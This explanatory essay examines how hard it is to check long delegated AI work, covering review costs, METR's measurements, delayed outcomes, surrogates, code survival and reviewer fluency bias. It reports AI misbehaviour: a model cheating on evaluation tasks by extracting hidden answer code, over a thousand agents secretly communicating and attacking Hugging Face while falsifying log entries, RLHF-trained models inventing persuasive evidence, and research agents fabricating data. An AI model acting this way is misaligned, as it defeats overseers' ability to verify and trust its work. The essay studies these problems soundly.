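Making the earlier example ten times as large shows the effect on delegation. An 80-hour task costs $8,000 if a person does it at $100 an hour, and an agent attempts it for $200. As before, the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a review catches 90% of failures, and the person redoes the task when the review finds one. L is the loss from an uncaught failure.

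| Review time | Delegating unchecked is cheapest | Delegating and checking is cheapest | Doing it oneself is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | L below $9,100 | $9,100 to $308,000 | above $308,000 |
| 20 hours | L below $19,100 | $19,100 to $218,000 | above $218,000 |
| 60 hours | L below $39,000 | never | above $39,000 |

If review takes 20 hours, again a quarter of the task time, every threshold is ten times its value in the 8-hour example. If the possible loss is also ten times as large, the buyer should make the same choice as before. With a flat 2-hour review, checking is worthwhile over a much wider range of possible losses. Even a free review isn't worthwhile when the possible loss is below $8,000, because the person would spend $8,000 redoing the work to avoid a smaller loss.

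At 60 hours, the review costs $6,000, occasionally redoing the task adds an average of $1,440, and the agent costs $200. The total is $7,640, only $360 less than doing the task by hand, before counting failures that the reviewer misses. If the potential loss from a failure is large enough to justify the review, it also justifies doing the task by hand.

The condition for checked delegation to be the cheapest choice at some value of L is

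h/T < c · (p − A/(wT))

Here h is the review time, T the time the task takes by hand, c the share of failures that the review catches, p the agent's success rate, A the agent's price and w the hourly wage. In this example, the right-hand side is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.025), or about 70%, so reviews of up to about 56 hours can be worthwhile. The limit falls to 43% of the task time if the agent succeeds half the time, and to 29% at the 35% success rate that OpenAI reported for tasks of four to eight hours.

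Leike's argument is about h/T, the ratio of review time to task time, and Wentworth's is mostly about c, the share of failures a review catches. If Wentworth is right that buyers don't know what to look for, and a review catches only 30% of failures, then reviewing can be the cheapest choice only when it takes less than about 23% of the task time. A review that takes a quarter of the task time is never the cheapest choice, even though checking is four times faster than doing.

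The example overstates the cost of fixing faults, because a reviewer who finds one in 80 hours of work can often repair it without starting again. If repairs cost a quarter as much as redoing the task, even the 60-hour review becomes the cheapest choice for losses between about $35,300 and $72,000. The saving may be smaller if the fault lies in an early choice that the rest of the work depends on.

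It optimistically assumes that the success and detection rates don't change with task length. An 80% success rate on 80-hour tasks is well beyond what anyone has reported for real work, and a 2-hour review of 80 hours of work would catch 90% of failures only if a very good test did most of the checking.

### METR's measurement ceiling

METR has had trouble with long tasks even though it can choose the tasks itself. It uses computer-scored tasks to try to keep checking time from growing with task length. This shifts much of the cost to preparing the tasks, and that cost rises as the tasks get longer.

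To find a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said that about 230 tasks had to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and that none was over 30 hours long. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 60.6 hours, twice the length of any task in the suite, so the top of the interval comes from extending a fitted curve past the data.

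With so few tasks, the estimates also depend on which ones METR happens to include. METR says this often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty, since reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. For these reasons, METR warned in May against relying on measurements above 16 hours.

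Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, or $12,000 at the wage in the example, and failed attempts don't provide a completion time. METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues still say in their title that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Scoring the tasks has become harder too. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR said the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. A scoring program saves evaluators work only while they can trust its results, and checking for cheating means examining how the model got its answer.

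In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access to the model. One task tested reasoning about conceptual arguments, where success is harder to define than in coding. A handful of tasks can show what a model does on difficult work, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed on work in general.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

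METR faced a different version of the problem in August, when it had to establish what a large group of agents had already done. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attempt to find out how the agents behaved and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, joined by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as a contractor, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to work with more data.

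OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

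A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading just one million tokens from each of the 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators also had to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later gave them 1,196, some of which were in the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of it.

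Random sampling is an efficient way to estimate coverage but a poor way to find rare events. If one message in a thousand revealed something important, a sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including one.

The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the whole record, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents picked out passages for people to read and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to spot-check this work, but the messages were hard to interpret without their context and the analyses were often hard to follow. They say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

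Some of the errors they did catch had gone unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent's analysis didn't make clear that an action was deceptive, and a second agent asked to review the same behaviour suggested the first had been too harsh.

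GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues say they didn't notice it lying, but aren't confident that they would have detected it. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but say an investigation like this would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help.

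About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Reviewers of ordinary work can usually assume that the log hasn't been falsified. Without that assumption, they have to check the log before they can use it to check anything else.

The investigators were fairly confident about the sequence of events and the agents' cooperation, but they called their answers preliminary. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's planned remedies, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR estimated a full investigation, including checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour,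 could take weeks or months.

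## Results that come late, spread out or cannot be compared

A buyer who can't practically inspect the work can still wait and see how it turns out. This works well when the result comes soon, affects the buyer and is easy to judge. A locksmith's customer knows within a minute whether the new lock opens. Many long delegated tasks fail at least one of these conditions.

The only problem with the tax return is that its result comes late. The tax authority may take years to object, but it will then say which item is wrong, and the tax rules settle the matter.

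A result can also be spread over so many people that nobody sees enough of it. Suppose an AI agent overcharges each of a company's 400,000 customers by 30 cents a month, a total of $120,000. The error appears on the next bill, and anyone can compare the bill with the price list, but few customers will notice 30 cents.

Other results arrive quickly and affect one person, who has nothing to compare them with. If an AI agent sells someone's house for $410,000, the owner knows the price immediately but not whether another negotiator would have got $430,000.

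The results of a company strategy have all three problems. Suppose a firm enters a new market on an AI system's advice. The profits take years to appear. Much of the cost is spread over departments that each lose some staff and managers' time, and nobody sees the total. Profits also depend on rivals and interest rates, and the firm never learns how it would have done had it stayed out. A long research programme has much the same problems, and its value may appear decades later in other people's work. The results of a hiring system are somewhat easier to judge, because the firm learns within a year or two how its recruits perform. But managers and training also affect that performance, and the firm never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

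### How slowly evidence builds

Suppose an investment adviser beats the market by 2% a year on average, and luck makes her margin vary with a standard deviation of 10% a year. Her client can compare her with the market every year, so the only problem is the noise. Researchers commonly use the t-statistic, an average divided by its standard error, and treat a value of about 2 as the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. After n years, the adviser's expected t-statistic is

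t = 2 / (10 / √n)

Setting t to 2 gives n = (2 × 10 / 2)² = 100 years.

Even then, about half of such advisers would have a t-statistic below 2, because luck also affects the measured average. A client who wants an 80% chance of confirming the adviser's skill needs about 200 years of returns. After ten years, the skilled adviser still has about a 26% chance of trailing the market, and an adviser with no skill has a 50% chance of being ahead of it.

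Security designs are harder still to check, because in most years the only evidence is the absence of a known break-in. Suppose a sound design has a 2% chance of a break-in each year and a flawed one has a 10% chance, and the owner initially thinks the two equally likely. Five years without a break-in raise the probability that the design is sound to only 60%. Reaching 95% takes about 35 such years, assuming the owner notices every break-in.

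Parallel cases shorten the wait. If the adviser manages 100 accounts whose luck is independent, one year provides as much evidence as a century with one account. But accounts that hold the same shares tend to do well or badly together. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two accounts, the number of years needed is

100 × (0.1 + 0.9 / N)

where N is the number of accounts. A hundred accounts then take about 11 years, and no number of accounts brings the wait below 10. Many copies of one AI model may make similar choices, so their results may be correlated in the same way.

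Running cases in parallel also doesn't shorten the delay within each one. If it takes a year to see whether a recruit is good, hiring a thousand recruits still means waiting a year. A company with one strategy has no parallel cases of its own, and other companies' strategies differ in ways that affect the results. The seller of an AI system could pool results from many buyers, but it has the most to lose from a bad finding.

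AI systems may also change before the evidence arrives. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5, so a buyer who collects a year of results may be judging a model she no longer uses. According to Catalini and colleagues, feedback delay and the limits of human cognition keep verification expensive.

### Why optimisation favours quick results

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that slow feedback also affects which goals society pursues well. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he imagines someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error won't work if they want to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because they have to understand why their advice would lead to a good outcome.

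Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful because it can search a huge number of strategies. Christiano therefore expects it to widen the advantage that easily measured goals already have over goals that are hard to measure. People will respond by creating proxies for what they care about, but he expects the proxies to diverge from the real goals over time. For example, law enforcement might reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures.

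In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, teachers who are paid a bonus for test scores neglect what the tests don't measure, and an employer can respond by weakening the bonus. Christiano thinks people will be able to correct bad proxies for a while, but that this will eventually become too complex for human reasoning and will itself require trial and error against some measurable target. He also expects states that resist the process to fall behind economically and militarily. In his account, people may never agree that something has gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

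In comments on the post, Wei Dai objects that AI could cause harm in many other ways, and that a vivid story might make readers think this is the main one. Carl Shulman doubts that the scenario would last. If AI systems are fairly well aligned, he expects people to use them to build better ones and to reverse problems such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks on Facebook. If people can no longer reverse such problems, he expects near-total loss of control. Christiano accepts that the period he describes could look brief to an onlooker. He also says his median expectation is that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

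Shulman's reply depends on people being able to tell when a proxy has stopped working. Online platforms offer some evidence on this, because they run many short experiments but care mostly about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

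The exceptions were mostly changes to content quality or pricing, and aggressive efforts to make money from game players. Facebook randomly selected some users and removed several quality terms, including its penalties for clickbait, from the formula that ranked their posts. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Facebook found the reversal, which supports Shulman, but it needed a two-year comparison, and a typical experiment would have favoured the worse option. Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence about reversals is scarce. Their long-term outcomes are business outcomes, such as daily user numbers, which a platform can predict accurately without knowing whether its users are better off.

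### Predicting late results from early ones

Doctors often judge a cancer treatment by whether tumours shrink, because finding out how long patients live takes years. Tumour size is then a surrogate for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the method with a randomised trial that gives money to parents of eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether the money helps the children finish high school ten years later, but they have only the children's enrolment, test scores and height at age ten. A separate dataset follows other children to 18. The researchers use it to estimate the surrogate index:

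h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The index is the average late outcome (Y) for children with a given set of early outcomes (S) and characteristics before the trial (X). The researchers calculate it for each child in the trial and estimate the long-term effect as the difference between the two groups' average index values.

The method makes three assumptions. The treatment must be assigned at random, or as good as random once the researchers account for X. The early and late outcomes must be related in the same way in both datasets. Once the researchers know the early outcomes and X, knowing who received the treatment must not help predict the late outcome. This last assumption fails if the money also improves social skills that nobody measured. It can also fail if a hidden factor affects both the early and late outcomes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding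 Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such a factor can make a change that increases short-term engagement look good even when it reduces the number of users who stay.

The method has done fairly well in tests. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the long-term results. Bernard and colleagues tested it on nine trials in development economics that lasted 5 to 20 years. On average it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, and its standard errors were about half the size of those from the actual long-term results. The smaller standard errors can make the estimates look more accurate than they are, because they don't include the bias from a failed assumption.

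The assumption that the two datasets are comparable is especially doubtful for AI work. Among human researchers, a clearly written report may indicate careful research, because careful people tend to both research and write well. An AI system can write clearly about research it did badly, and an index fitted to people's reports would then overrate its report.

Optimising for a surrogate can break its link to the long-term outcome. A participant in the platform workshop gave the example of a company that finds that users active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. The company could raise 7-day activity by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows that the choice of surrogate also matters. After the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month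 revenue, but a policy optimised directly for revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. Surrogates therefore let a buyer wait less often, but someone still has to wait for the first results, and for new ones when the work changes enough to outdate the old ones.

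### Random comparisons

Assigning cases at random to an AI system or a person supplies the missing comparison and, on average, balances the other causes of the result between the two groups. This method assumes that there are many cases, that the treatment of one case doesn't affect the others, and that the buyer can wait for the outcome.

Hiring meets these conditions better than strategy does. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel at a firm that received 70,884 applications. The firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Among the 53,660 applicants in the first two groups, AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than human interviews. Human recruiters evaluated the applicants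 and made the hiring decisions in both groups, so the experiment tested AI only as an interviewer. Retention is also only a proxy for how well people do the job.

A randomised experiment measures only the step it randomises. *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment in which 4,323 people applied for four jobs and 1,108 completed an AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned those 1,108 to one of two types of recruiter. The experiment can show how recruiters use the interview, but it provides no evidence about the roughly three-quarters of applicants who didn't complete one.

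In medical screening, early and late results can differ in strength. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Among the first 80,033 women, the cancer detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later rates of 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work for radiologists.

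The higher number of cancers found is an early result, and some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. But most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a benefit. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are a later and better test of what the readers missed. They were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial set out to show that AI was no worse on this measure, which requires less evidence than showing it was better.

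### Judging how the work was done

When the result would come too late, an overseer can examine the process instead. The investment client can ask the adviser why she expects a share to rise and how much she invests in one idea. The client can get these answers in an afternoon, while the result would take a century.

This assumes that the overseer knows which processes lead to good results, and that knowledge usually comes from earlier cases with clear outcomes. Security engineers know that storing passwords as plain text is dangerous because attackers have exploited it many times, so they don't need to wait for a break-in to reject a new design that does it. Few comparable records exist for corporate strategy, so a reviewer may end up rewarding analysis that looks thorough, which an AI system can produce whether or not its advice is good.

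The overseer also needs an accurate record of the process, which the Hugging Face investigators couldn't take for granted.

Examining the process can still rule out bad work. An AI interviewer can sound fluent while asking irrelevant questions, or reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job. A recruiter can find both faults by reading transcripts. To learn whether the relevant questions predict good performance, the firm has to track how the people it hired perform.

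### AI-written code months after delivery

Code is easier to track over time than most work, because software projects record every later change. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 changes that five AI coding tools made to 6,299 public projects. They ran fault-finding programs before and after each change, then checked whether the new faults were still in the latest version. About 23% of the 464,900 faults they tracked were still there, and the share was about the same for faults more than nine months old.

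Nearly 90% of the faults the tools introduced were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Liu and colleagues didn't follow comparable changes by people, so their figures can't show whether AI code is worse than code written by people. A fault can also disappear without being fixed, because somebody deleted the code around it.

Other researchers have made the comparison, usually by following pull requests (proposed changes that a project reviews before merging). *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reviews several such studies, including work by Popescu and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and Kraishan. It also discusses Xia and Miller's *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). The table includes an earlier study by Rahman's team.

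| Study | What it followed | For how long | AI code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Lines added by five agents | 3 days to 3 weeks | Changed sooner |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests in 218 projects | 30 days | 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix |
| Kraishan | The most-changed file in each pull request | 90 days | Changed less often or about as often, depending on the agent |
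| Xia and Miller | Lines added in 182 projects | Up to a year | Changed at a similar rate, but to fix faults at a 49% higher rate |
| Rahman and colleagues (earlier study) | Lines added in 215 projects | At least 5 months | Changed at a 17% lower rate |

To test how much of the disagreement comes from measurement, Rahman and colleagues reanalysed their 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Results for Devin, an agent that works more independently, depended on the method. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as an independent case, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's code changing sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 did, about what they would expect by chance. Thousands of lines may contain only a few independent pieces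 of evidence, and the adviser's correlated accounts cause the same problem.

The choice of files also affects the comparison. About a third of the human lines were in folders of third-party or automatically generated code, which developers tend to replace all at once. With those folders included, 50% of human lines later changed, compared with 30% without them, while the agents' share stayed almost the same. Xia and Miller's finding about fixes also depended on how they sorted changes into fixes and other work.

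How long code lasts is only a proxy for its quality. Developers may leave a line alone because it works or because nobody uses it, and they may change a good line to add a feature. The tasks were also not assigned at random, so agents may have received easier ones than people did.

The evidence also arrived late. Rahman and colleagues studied pull requests from before August 2025 and published their analysis in November 2026. Their results therefore describe agents that predate GPT-5, and by the time they were published, newer models had far longer time horizons.

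## What people without expertise check

A buyer who can't wait for the result usually has to judge the work by reading it. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, includes a client, Anna, who wants to sell her condo. She moved out in August 2024 and asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, because sellers must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. If her sale falls through and she takes too long to find another buyer, she could lose the tax break.

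Anna can see that the agent answered her question, covered both dates and gave a reason, but she won't notice that a deadline is missing unless she already knows about it. She still has to decide whether to accept the advice, so she relies on what any reader can judge, such as how clear and detailed the answer is and how confident it sounds.

Psychologists have found that people tend to treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily readable statements true more often than chance would predict.

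Fluency is a tolerable guide to a report's reliability when the people who write well mostly know the subject, as with reports by human researchers. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026) that earlier software did little to weaken this link. A spreadsheet could pass on a wrong input but didn't invent arithmetic, and a search engine could return irrelevant sources but, unlike generative AI, couldn't make them up.

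### Looking right and being right

Suppose a reviewer approves a share A of the work she sees, and a share q of it is actually right. The gap between looking right and being right is A − q. Her approvals come from two sources:

A = s · q + f · (1 − q)

Here s is the share of good work she approves and f is the share of faulty work she approves. In the earlier cost examples, c was the share of failures a review catches, so f is 1 − c.

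A buyer's approval rate can match the true success rate even when her review is poor. Suppose 60 of 100 reports are right, and she approves 70% of the right ones and 45% of the faulty ones. She then approves 42 right reports and 18 faulty ones. Her approval rate is 60%, the same as the true success rate, but 30% of the reports she accepts are wrong. If she had accepted every report without reading it, 40% would have been wrong. She therefore needs to know how often she approves faulty reports, and measuring that takes someone who can tell which reports are right.

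### Length and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most participants didn't know the right answers. Some questions were multiple-choice, from school to professional level, and others were trivia. The researchers picked questions of varied difficulty, on which the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) were right between 50% and 63% of the time.

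In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, participants rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, ranked such pairs correctly 75% to 78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

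In the second experiment, with 179 participants, the models had to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Participants trusted the confident wording more, as one would hope. They also trusted the longer explanations more, but they were no better at spotting wrong answers after a long explanation than after a single sentence (54% against 57% by the same measure).

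Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal probability by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. Participants' confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely in these responses, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't get any better. They had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The matched wording helped participants judge when to doubt an answer but didn't help them find a better one. It could still help a buyer who can send the doubtful answers to an expert.

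The models in these experiments are old, and participants answering the trivia questions weren't allowed to look anything up. With better models, people who trust a long explanation would be right more often, but its length wouldn't be any better evidence that the answer is correct.

### Training on approval

Developers train many models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model, the reward model, to predict such ratings, and then train the first model to score well with it. If the raters approve work that only looks right, the training rewards the model for producing more work like it.

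In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. They asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. The 10 who judged the programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges were paid more for correct judgments.

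The training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them. The last two columns cover problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Faulty outputs approved before training | Faulty outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained on judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
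| Reading questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its faulty programs were harder to read, so the judges relied on their tests, and some of those programs passed every test. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers.

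Later work cast serious doubt on the training half of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward model was never given the passage each question was about, so it couldn't have recognised a correct answer. The model being trained was given so little of the passage that in roughly 86% to 88% of cases it couldn't have worked out the answer. It therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly.

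Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with general preferences. They used a newer model that could read the whole passage, and gave the passage to the reward model as well. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling as reward rose. When they cut the passages again, accuracy fell back to little better than guessing, although the newer model still didn't reproduce the original pattern. They didn't repeat the human study or repair the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

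The finding about the judges holds up better than the one about RLHF. Whatever produced the faulty outputs, people with a few minutes each approved about half to two-thirds of them. The faulty setup also put the reward model in the same position as a reader who doesn't know the subject. Without the passage, it could reward an argument only for sounding good. Once the grader and the model both had the evidence, giving correct answers became the easier way to score well.

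### What experts reward

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as legal briefs, spreadsheets and slide decks. For 220 of them, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work from AI models and from other professionals and judged which was better. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

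Experts also judge work by its appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons, and was particularly strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was the most accurate, and its losses were mainly due to formatting errors. Prompting it to check its files more carefully, mostly for layout, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. A win rate therefore reflects both appearance and substance. This doesn't show that the experts were fooled, since layout is part of the job in a client presentation.

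A win rate also counts every loss equally. Other experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losses, most often as "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like a false diagnosis. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so about one in 55 of all its deliverables was catastrophic.

GDPval also measures how long review takes, which was an assumption in the earlier cost examples. The tasks in the subset took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's deliverable took 109 minutes, or 27% of the task time. If a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result, and does the task herself when it isn't good enough, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that she would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without AI, saving about 44 minutes, although the model is 90 times faster than she is. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time,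 she would be slower than working alone. Even a model that never failed would make her only about 3.6 times as fast if she still reviewed everything.

The 109 minutes is an expert's checking time. A client without the expertise might finish sooner because she knows fewer things to look for. Her h and c in the cost formula would both be lower.

Models have improved a great deal since, but the newer figures are less informative about what a human expert would accept. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects, but gives no overall score. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaces the expert graders with an AI model that uses a rubric and an expert's reference answer. Three such judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time,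 so they are about as consistent as the professionals were, but this doesn't show that their grades are correct.

GDPval's prompts also supply nearly all the context a task needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested longer assignments in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, one finance task requires searching about 2,000 files on a private equity deal, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Someone who receives a tidy memo on such a deal would have to search the same files to find what it missed.

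### Reviewers who had already done the work

The most demanding check in recent research used reviewers who had spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

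The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The human authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One criticised the agent for concluding that no useful signal existed after a few had failed. Both objected to the choice of data, which the agents had partly picked by hand or made up. A reader who checked only that the experiments ran and the numbers matched would have found little wrong.

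A non-expert might also have rejected the papers, but because they were badly written, not because their reasoning was weak. Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to make their drafts more accessible. Clearer writing would have made the weak reasoning harder to notice without fixing it.

The agents could consult AI reviewers as they worked, who raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But the reviewers listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports. Knowing about a fault is less useful without knowing how much it matters, which is hard to judge without experience in the field.

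Kirgis and colleagues call their results early evidence. They covered only two papers because grading took experts days. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team are also publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without people. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

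### How much expertise is enough

None of these experiments compares reviewers with different amounts of knowledge. The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, which is more encouraging because moderate knowledge seems to bring most of the benefit. Sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

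Knowledge of the subject mattered more than knowledge of programming. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but states exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce, and who notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case. She can't read the code, but she knows what the right numbers look like, so her check depends on her knowledge of accounting rather than on how the work reads.

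A model made these ratings too. It judged expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and verified success required evidence such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's confirmation. Someone who asks for tests is therefore more likely both to count as an expert and to have a verified success, so the method itself produces some of the gap. The user's confirmation is weak evidence, since a novice may be satisfied with a wrong result. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the results or whether they held up.

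### Two sets of invented sources

Lack of expertise doesn't explain every failure to check. In 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court that contained AI-generated errors, including invented citations. Opposing lawyers found the errors, which the firm's own review had missed, as Frey recounts in Social Europe.

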